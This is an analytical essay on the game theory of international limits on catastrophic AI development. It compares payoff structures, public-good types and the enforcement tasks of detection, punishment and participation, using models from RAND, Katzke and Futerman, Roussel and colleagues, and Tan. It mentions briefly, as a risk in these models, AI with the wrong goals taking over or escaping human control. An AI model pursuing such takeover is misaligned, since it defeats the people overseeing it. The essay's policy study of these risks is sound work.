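# The Game Structure of Catastrophic AI Risk Limits and the Enforcement Each Structure Needs

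## The games, the kinds of public good and the tasks of enforcement

An AI limit is an agreed restriction on developing or deploying artificial intelligence that could cause a catastrophe. Examples include a cap on the size of training runs and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Researchers who study whether states would keep such limits rely mostly on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the economics of public goods. Both fields address why two rival states might build a system that could escape human control, even though both would be safer if neither did.

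Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a common argument. If American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, Washington may lose a strategic advantage. If Beijing restrains its developers while suspecting that American laboratories are working in secret, China has every reason to defect. So restraint makes sense for either government only when it is confident that the other is constrained too. This explains a good deal, but it leaves open whether a government with that confidence would hold back willingly or try to pull ahead.

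### The limits people have proposed

The bluntest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized a statement whose signatories want governments to impose one (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would stay in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and strong public support (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

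*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Because better algorithms can make up for less computing power, it restricts some research as well, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might verify those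 restrictions. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses the same regime as its model of what governments would need to be able to impose if they concluded that further development was too dangerous.

Others want milder limits, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues for slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, with attention to verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, and rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. Wagman would have governments agree in advance on warning signs, such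 as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, and pause specified work when those signs appear. Governments have settled very little. In November 2026 President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found few further details in China's record of the meeting.

### Four payoffs and the games they make

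Take two states and give each two choices. *Restraint* means keeping to the limit, and *racing* means developing as fast as possible. Each state then faces four possible results, which game theorists label with four letters:

- T, the temptation: it races while the other restrains.
- R, the reward: both restrain.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it restrains while the other races.

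Two comparisons determine which game the states are playing. The first is whether a state does better by holding back (R) or racing (T) when the other holds back. The second is whether it does better by racing (P) or holding back alone (S) when the other races. The numbers below are arbitrary, but a higher number is better for the state concerned. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

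| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both restrain |

In the prisoner's dilemma a state does better by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 against a rival that restrains, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that races. Both states reason this way and end up with 2 each, although 3 each was available. In harmony restraint is best whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a treaty. (Harmony requires only that R exceed T and S exceed P. The full order in the table is one case of it.)

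The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, lies between these two. A state wants to restrain if its rival will, and to race if its rival will, so everything turns on what it expects. Suppose it puts the chance that the other side restrains at p. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P, so restraint is the better bet when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

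With the payoffs in the table, the state will restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Lowering only S, from 1 to −5, makes betrayal much worse for the state and raises the required confidence from 1/2 to 7/8. Both states still like joint restraint best, and it is still an equilibrium, but either will now abandon it if it sees more than a 1/8 chance that the other will cheat. Joint restraint can therefore be hard to achieve in an assurance game even though neither side wants to cheat.

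Wagman's account also needs a qualification here. Confidence in the other side solves an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that is certain of its rival's restraint earns its highest payoff by racing. People who disagree about whether a treaty needs inspectors or penalties are often disagreeing, without noticing, about whether T is larger than R.

The literature discusses two other games. In chicken, the order is T > R > S > P, so joint racing is the worst result for both. Each side would hold back if it were sure the other would race, but tries to persuade the other that it will race regardless. Leaving aside random choices, one side races and the other holds back in equilibrium. The second game is choosing a common standard, like deciding which side of the road to drive on. The players may disagree over which standard to pick, but once they have settled on one,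 nobody gains by departing from it.

Real limits would involve more than two states. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma for N countries. If z countries cooperate, each country that defects receives bz and each country that cooperates receives −c + dz, where c > d ≥ b > 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by defecting, however many others cooperate, each gains whenever another one cooperates, and all of them would prefer an outcome with some cooperation to the equilibrium, which has none.

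With ten countries, b and d equal to 1 and c equal to 4, each country gets 6 if all cooperate. If one drops out, it gets 9 and the other nine get 5 each. A country always gets 3 more by dropping out than by staying, but if all ten drop out, each gets 0 instead of 6. The formula treats all countries as identical, which is not true of the United States, China and Portugal in AI, but it does show the incentive to let others carry the burden.

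### The kinds of public good

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. A global public good has these properties across borders. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, points out that pure cases are rare and that clean air and the eradication of a disease are among the closest. Safety from an AI catastrophe would also come close.

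Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. In the 1980s they worked out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. The standard example is a low-lying island where each household maintains its own stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in at the lowest point however high the neighbours build. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

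Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, extended this to five kinds of global public good. He calls the best-shot kind a *single best effort*, and his example is deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country or coalition can do for the whole planet. Eradicating polio is a *weakest-link* good, since the virus can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on *aggregate effort*, because it requires reducing total emissions, of which a country like Monaco produces very little. Protecting the ozone layer also depends on aggregate effort. *Mutual restraint* requires countries to refrain from doing something, as they have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945. *Coordination* requires countries to do the same thing, such as measuring time in the same way.

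AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's assessment of how hard enforcement is for each kind of public good. He expects little trouble with single best efforts or with coordination, though a common standard needs enough adopters to take hold. He considers aggregate effort and mutual restraint hard to enforce. Weakest-link goods are also hard to enforce, except when supplying them requires only coordination. This exception covers the assurance game, in which every country would do its part if the rest did theirs.

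The earlier theory ranks the goods differently, with weakest-link goods *less* undersupplied than ordinary public goods and best-shot goods more so. A household gains nothing by neglecting its stretch of dyke, because it floods its own fields along with everyone else's. With a best-shot good, each player can wait and hope that somebody else pays. Barrett is more optimistic about asteroids because he is thinking of a country whose own benefit exceeds the full cost of deflecting one. Even then, Anomaly notes, leaders would rather leave the bill to other countries that could afford it. Barrett also has reason to worry about weakest links, since a failed state may be unable to do its part even if it wants to. Anomaly concludes from this that every country has an interest in the stability of the others.

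Barrett's five kinds of public good are defined by more than one criterion. Best effort, aggregate effort and weakest link describe how separate contributions combine into a result, while mutual restraint describes the contribution itself, which is holding back. An AI limit is a case of mutual restraint, but we can't infer from that whether one cheat would ruin the result for everyone or only make it somewhat worse.

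### What states want and how their actions combine

The games describe what each player wants to do, given what the others do. The rules for public goods describe how separate actions combine into a level of safety or risk. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) similarly distinguishes how far individual interests diverge from the group's from how far the outcome depends on a single actor or on many.

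The kind of public good does not by itself determine the game. A weakest-link danger, for example, need not be an assurance game, as a few made-up cases show. In each case, two states decide whether to contribute to a shared good. For an AI limit, contributing means restraint. The letters mean the same as before.

| How contributions combine | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: each state gains 3 only if both contribute; contributing costs 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Assurance game (T and P tie) |
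| The same, plus a prize of 3 for a state that races alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Aggregate effort: each contribution gives both states 2; contributing costs 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The same, but contributing costs 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |
| Best shot: each state gains 3 if at least one contributes; contributing costs 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Chicken (R and S tie) |

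In the first two rows, a single racer destroys everyone's safety, including its own. The private gain from racing alone, which might be military superiority or a commercial lead, turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The two aggregate-effort rows differ only in how much a country gives up by restraining itself, and that difference is enough to separate a prisoner's dilemma from a situation that needs no agreement. So a correct claim about how AI risk adds up across countries can still leave open what any government has reason to do. That also depends on what governments would give up through restraint, what they would gain by racing, and how they see both.

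### Detecting, punishing and getting states to join

Enforcement involves three tasks: detecting breaches, punishing them, and getting states to join. A treaty can succeed at one and fail at another, though people tend to conflate them.

Detection is the first task because governments can't respond to violations they don't know about. For large training runs, Scher and colleagues rely on frontier AI's need for thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Governments would trace these chips through supply chains, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and then monitor how their owners use them. Forbidden research leaves fewer physical traces, so governments would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. In an assurance game, detection is the most important enforcement task because good monitoring raises p.

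In a prisoner's dilemma, someone must also punish cheating. Wagman regards perfect verification as impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the consequences severe enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. Let q be the chance that others catch a state racing alone, and F the penalty it then suffers. The temptation disappears when qF > T − R. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first table, T − R is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2 if monitors catch half of all breaches, and 10 if they catch one in ten. A penalty of that size turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the states still need confidence in each other. Up to a point, heavier penalties can make up for weaker monitoring, and better monitoring for lighter penalties. But the formula leaves out delay, and a penalty is of little use if it arrives after the cheat has won the race or caused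 the catastrophe.

Getting states to join a treaty is a separate problem from getting them to comply, because a state that never signs breaks no promise. Barrett stresses that international law has a norm that states should comply with the treaties they have signed, but no norm that obliges them to sign, and that sovereignty includes the freedom to refuse. This gap could be serious for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last longer, but that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore offers security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join. It sets out sanctions, export controls on chips and, as a last resort, disruption of AI projects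 for states that don't.

Barrett goes further and argues that getting states to join a treaty is harder than getting them to comply. The most damage a member can do by cheating is to behave as it would outside the treaty, so any threat strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, and compliance "comes free of charge". That seems right when members can all see what the others do, but the conclusion holds only to the extent that they can detect cheating, which makes it less convincing for AI. Rivals can respond at once when a state withdraws openly, whereas a state that trains a forbidden model in secret keeps benefiting from their restraint until they find out.

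Inside a country, courts and police do much of the enforcement. Two firms that sign a lawful contract can rely on a judge to enforce it, whether or not either firm would find it worthwhile to punish a breach. States have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations, including Fearon in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, call this condition anarchy. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. AI Impacts considered a world government as a solution and thought it unlikely to arrive before superintelligence could. Barrett (1999) writes that this kind of decentralization is "fatal to the collective good" in a prisoner's dilemma that states play only once. When states deal with each other repeatedly, they can at least answer a breach with one of their own.

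An agreement that survives under these conditions is *self-enforcing*. In Barrett's definition, no country can gain by staying out of it and no party can gain by failing to carry it out. The threat of punishment that sustains the agreement is the difficult part, because the states that would have to punish must want to when the time comes. Barrett applies two tests. Each punisher must do best by punishing, given that the others do, and the punishers as a group must not prefer to forgive the offender and carry on.

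Large agreements tend to fail the second test. In the ten-country game, suppose the countries threaten to abandon the treaty altogether if anyone defects. If one does, the other nine still get 5 each by continuing to cooperate and would get nothing by carrying out their threat, so they continue. The defector, having foreseen this, keeps its 9. With only five countries in the same game, the four left behind would get nothing from cooperating (4 in benefits less 4 in costs). They lose nothing by abandoning the treaty, so their threat to do so is believable.

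## One-shot models: when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game

Whether a state would want to cheat depends on whether T exceeds R, and it helps to know this before asking how to punish cheating. Several researchers have tried to answer this question for advanced AI with one-shot models, in which two states each choose once, simultaneously, between restraint and racing.

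*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), the earliest formal model of an AI race, assumes that all the teams are already racing and that each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, hostility between teams makes disaster more likely. Less obviously, so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. Later models keep the trade-off between speed and safety but let states decide whether to race.

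### RAND's dividing line

The simplest of these models comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A. The other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. And if either races, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. The four payoffs are then:

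- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is a country's average gain from racing while its rival holds back, which equals the increase in its chance of winning times the difference in payoff between winning and losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and in an assurance game if it is smaller. P exceeds S by the same (0.5 − x)(A − B), so racing is always the best reply to a racer. Harmony would require coming second to be better than coming first, or caution to make a country more likely to win.

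Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain is 16 and the dividing line is c = 16. The condition for restraint from the general assurance game simplifies here, so that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, or 16/c.

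| c | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Assurance game | 80% |
| 40 | 36 | 60 | 20 | 4 | Assurance game | 40% |
| 160 | −84 | 60 | −100 | −116 | Assurance game | 10% |

A race that has only just changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game may therefore still not produce restraint, because a state will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too.

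A better payoff for the loser also helps, as does a smaller advantage from racing alone. If the loser received 60 instead of 20, the line would fall from 16 to 8. If racing alone gave a 90% chance of victory instead of 70%, the line would rise from 16 to 32. Because c is an average over what might happen, a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 160 puts a country exactly on the original line.

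Restraint in this model only means slower development, because one of the countries always ends up with AGI. That fits Amodei's speed limits better than a ban on superintelligence. Suppose instead that restraint means nobody builds the technology, that both countries then get 0, and that a country racing alone is sure to win. With the same prizes, T is 100 − c, R is 0, P is 60 − c and S is 20 − c. The countries are then in an assurance game only when c exceeds 100, and in a prisoner's dilemma when c is between 60 and 100. Below 60, they would both rather race together than stop together, so they have nothing to negotiate. Between 20 and 60, the order is T > P > R > S, which is called *deadlock*. Both countries would therefore have to fear AI far more to sign a treaty that gives up its benefits than one that delays them.

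*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models each round of its race as a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. The race becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over the rounds. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their probability of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

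### Does the danger of a race make it an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of their opponents, who want the United States to race. These opponents assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

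If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, a country that races must get past three dangers. First, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the country's data centres before its AI project succeeds. If no attack comes, the builders must control a system that is stronger than any army and that improved so quickly that there was little time to develop ways to control it. If they manage that too, the few people in charge will hold the same overwhelming power over their own country, so American democracy might not survive if the United States wins the race.

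Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. (This reads the first number in each cell of their table as the second player's payoff, as their text requires.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably need little enforcement, since no rational state would want to break it. They also expect inspections to be easier than in most arms control, where inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from those used for most civilian AI, and no economy would yet depend on its product.

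The one-in-nine figure is sensitive to its assumptions, though, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. Given that 10% risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

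A decisive military advantage makes a race more dangerous, which raises c in RAND's formula, but it also makes losing worse, which raises A − B. The confidence a state needs depends on the ratio between the two and falls only if c grows faster than A − B. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the danger is large, but their case for light enforcement requires it to grow faster than the harm from losing.

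Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and reach the assurance game after three revisions.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
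| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline (T equals R) |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The dangers they list include a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. The others call for laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time than a race allows. Much safety research would also lose its value, because finding out that a model is dangerous achieves little if the race keeps everyone from stopping.

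The states remain in a prisoner's dilemma because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower only P, the payoff for joint racing. In RAND's model, a lone racer also causes the catastrophe, so greater danger lowers both P and T, the payoff for racing alone. The type of game therefore depends largely on whether a single racer is enough to cause the catastrophe.

Their doubts about decisive advantage do lower T. A state with very advanced AI might dominate one whose AI is far behind, but not one that trails only slightly. Large leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal a trained model, imitate it through its public interface or sabotage the data centre. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could create a large lead but would also make it more likely that no human stays in control.

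The game finally becomes an assurance game when R is raised from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of working together on safety and a lower risk of war. That increase is plausible, but someone who expects little from cooperation between Washington and Beijing could leave R at 3 and accept everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, answering that no rival is certain to race and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

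### Four worlds and their thresholds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before states will stop racing. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs each state C. W runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The winner's safety level, s, is the chance that it keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer's victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

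Racing improves a state's odds of winning, and a quantity called σ determines by how much. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Since one side always wins in their model, it is easier to think of σ as the part that luck plays in deciding which. Write k for (1 − s)/σ and L for the chance that a state loses when both make the same choice. The state then prefers to pause

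- against a rival that pauses, if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e<sup>−k</sup>) × L − 1
- against a rival that races, if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e<sup>k</sup> − 1) × L − 1.

Take two equally capable states, so that L is 1/2, and let W be 1 and σ be 0.2. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 68% of the time. R is 0.5, T is 0.577 − 0.102C, P is 0.425 − 0.15C and S is 0.321 − 0.102C. The two thresholds fall at about 0.76 and 2.16, which gives three of the paper's four "worlds":

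- **Preemption**, when C is below 0.76. Both race, and with these payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Trust**, when C is between 0.76 and 2.16. This is the assurance game.
- **Safe Harmony**, when C is above 2.16. Each state pauses whatever the other does.

Harmony is possible here, unlike in RAND's model, because pausing reduces the risk even when the other state races. The careful state still has a 32% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 10%, compared with 15% when both race.

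The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. Both race if C is below about 0.70, and both pause if it is above about 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The leader's advantage lets it be careful, but the laggard will pause only if it fears catastrophe about twice as much as it would need to at parity. Any penalties would therefore have to deter the laggard.

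C is measured against the difference between winning and losing, so to reach the threshold of 0.76, a government only has to think that catastrophe is worse than defeat by about three-quarters of the amount by which victory is better than defeat. But a government that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe has a C of 0, so it races. America holds this view in Katzke and Futerman's example.

The 15% risk is the model's weakest input. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys. In one, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%. Fifteen per cent is within the range of these figures, but none of them implies it.

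Changing the risk of racing also changes its speed advantage, because s determines both. Lowering the risk from 15% to 5% raises the lower threshold at parity from 0.76 to 1.21, but would raise it to 4.28 if racing kept the speed advantage it had at 15%. A government that thinks it can move fast at little risk is therefore much harder to persuade than the published figures suggest. Reducing the role of luck by halving σ to 0.1, with the risk back at 15%, also raises the lower threshold, to 1.59, because speed then counts for more.

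### The case for racing

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, is an influential argument for an American victory in the AI race. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In RAND's terms, he thinks A − B is enormous because he expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage.

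Aschenbrenner does take the danger of catastrophe into account. He argues that only a healthy lead would give the democracies enough margin for error in the volatile period around the arrival of superintelligence, and that only American leadership could realistically produce a nonproliferation regime. RAND's model can't represent this argument, because in it racing always adds to the risk. Roussel and colleagues' model partly supports him, since a state with a clear lead is more willing to pause. But in their model the state that is behind keeps racing, and if China stays close behind, the United States never gets the margin for error it was racing to gain.

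Other economists build rivalry into what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) assumes that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Taking care over safety slows the growth of capability, so each state does better by taking less care, whatever the other does. The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but the security formula alone yields one only if ψ is greater than 1. If ψ is less than 1, both states are more secure when both race, so neither has any reason to want a treaty. The formula also has no term for catastrophe, so it cannot show whether fear of one would stop a race.

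*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) poses a harder challenge, because it includes the catastrophe and finds that, when the winner takes all, it doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead. Suppose the first state to deploy AGI spends I and wins a prize V with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe in which both states lose D. The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels, and a state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, it will deploy for any prize above 20, even though its expected payoff is negative for any prize below 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

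The algebra is right, but Tan compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first, and leaves out the outcome in which both states hold back. RAND's model gives the same result for that narrower comparison, since c also drops out of P − S. Tan acknowledges the difference, saying that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his own the rival is already accelerating. The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter states while they still have a real chance of stopping together, but not once each takes the other's deployment for granted.

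Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If a state believes it is more likely than its rival to keep AGI under control, its gain from leading increases by D times the difference between the two probabilities. For example, if D is 100 and a state gives itself a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival 50%, the gain increases by 10. A worse catastrophe would increase it further. Both rivals can easily believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in public remarks by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which removes the incentive to go first as the loser's share approaches half. Raising B has the same effect in RAND's model.

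### When the two states see different games

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and none of these models measures them. Roussel and colleagues believe C is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. They may be right about the direction, but a poll showing that the public is worried about AI doesn't show whether the White House or the Chinese leadership puts C above 0.76. Leaders also have their own interests, and Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president facing an election may favour a policy that is bad for the country in the long run.

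Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment, and they name differing perceptions as a limitation. When perceptions differ, the less worried government can lead both to race. In their model, with the earlier values of A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, suppose one government puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 40. The first sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever its rival does. The second sees an assurance game and would hold back only if it were at least 40% confident that its rival would too. If it understands how the first government sees the game, it will expect that government to race and will race as well.

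Better monitoring alone would not help this pair, because the first government's payoffs have to change. That would take evidence that raises its estimate of c above 16, a share of more than 50 for the loser, or an expected penalty of more than 6, which requires a penalty above 12 if monitors detect half of all breaches.

Two governments could also both put c at 40 and still race if each wrongly believes the other puts it at 10. Preventing this race doesn't require a penalty. Inspections could correct the mistake by showing each government that the other is holding back, but frank talks about the risks might work as well, since each has misjudged how much the other fears a catastrophe.

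## Models of a race over time: how fast a breach must be detected

One-shot models leave no time to respond to a breach. In practice, governments and AI companies keep revising their plans, so a state that breaks a limit has to consider what the others will do once they find out. The prospect of their response can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as they detect the breach soon enough.

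### The threat of a permanent race

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 every year, and there is no fixed final year. Both follow a rule called a *grim trigger*: restrain as long as nobody has raced, and race forever once anybody has. A state that keeps to the limit gets 3 every year. If it races, it gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year. Let δ be the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If both states would really carry out the threat, breaking the limit doesn't pay when

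δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is 1/2 here. Permanent racing is still an equilibrium too, so the threat makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

This assumes that the rival notices the breach within a year. If the rival takes n years, the cheat collects 4 in each of them, and restraint holds only if δ<sup>n</sup> is at least 1/2. Detection can therefore take at most six years when δ is 0.9, and at most one year when δ is 0.7.

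The threat also works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. If both states know which round is the last, neither has any reason to hold back in it, so both will race in that round whatever happened before. Threatening to race in the last round therefore can't deter a breach in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both states race from the start. Under the *folk theorem* of game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in games with no known end.

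AI fits this theorem badly, because a victory or a catastrophe could end the game before anyone can carry out the threat.

### When the race can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues at RAND allow for this in a repeated version of their model. In each round, both countries choose between restraint and racing, and there is a chance h that one of them builds AGI. If that happens, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and play stops. Otherwise, each collects an interim return, meaning the ordinary benefits of somewhat better AI, and they play again. Each country's interim return is C if both restrain, D if both race, and F if it races alone.

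Write K for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from racing alone that marked the dividing line in the one-shot model. Under a grim trigger, restraint holds if

c + [(1 − h)/h] × (C − D) > hK + (1 − h)(F − D).

Without interim returns, the condition for sustaining restraint is c > hK, which is easier to meet than the one-shot condition, c > K. A country that cheats has only a chance h of winning its head start before the other responds, but it sets off a permanent race and is certain to bear the loss c eventually. In the earlier example, K was 16 and c was 10, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, the same two countries can sustain restraint as long as h, the chance of AGI in each round, is below 62.5%.

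RAND's countries discover a breach after one round. If discovery takes n rounds, h in the condition becomes 1 − (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>, the chance that AGI arrives before anyone notices. With K at 16 and c at 10, the longest lag that restraint survives is:

| Chance of AGI in each round | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 rounds |
| 20% | 4 rounds |
| 50% | 1 round |
| Above 62.5% | None |

Monitoring that is fast enough while AGI is far off may therefore be too slow when it is close. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance constant and mention a changing one for later work. A rising chance could undermine restraint well before it gets high. If both countries can foresee a round in which no monitoring will be fast enough, they know they will race then, and restraint unravels backward from that round just as it does from a known last round.

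Interim returns can make restraint harder. If racing gives both countries better products and weapons in every round, then D is larger than C, and countries that keep to the limit give up some benefit each time. When h is 10%, the countries expect nine rounds of these returns before AGI arrives. If F equals D, the agreement in the example survives only if joint racing yields less than about 0.93 more per round than joint restraint, which is very little next to the difference of 80 between winning and losing. When h is 1%, that limit falls to about 0.1. If AGI is further away, countries have less reason to cheat for the prize, but they also give up the ordinary benefits of racing for more rounds.

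Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is unlikely in any one round, restraint is stable if C is greater than D. They don't show that C is greater than D, but it might be, for example if accidents during a race turned the public against AI. A broader limit, such as the cap below today's frontier in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, gives up more of these returns than a speed limit on new models.

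### A race against a safety threshold

In RAND's model the danger comes all at once, with AGI, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) it can build up and recede. The players are two profit-maximizing firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

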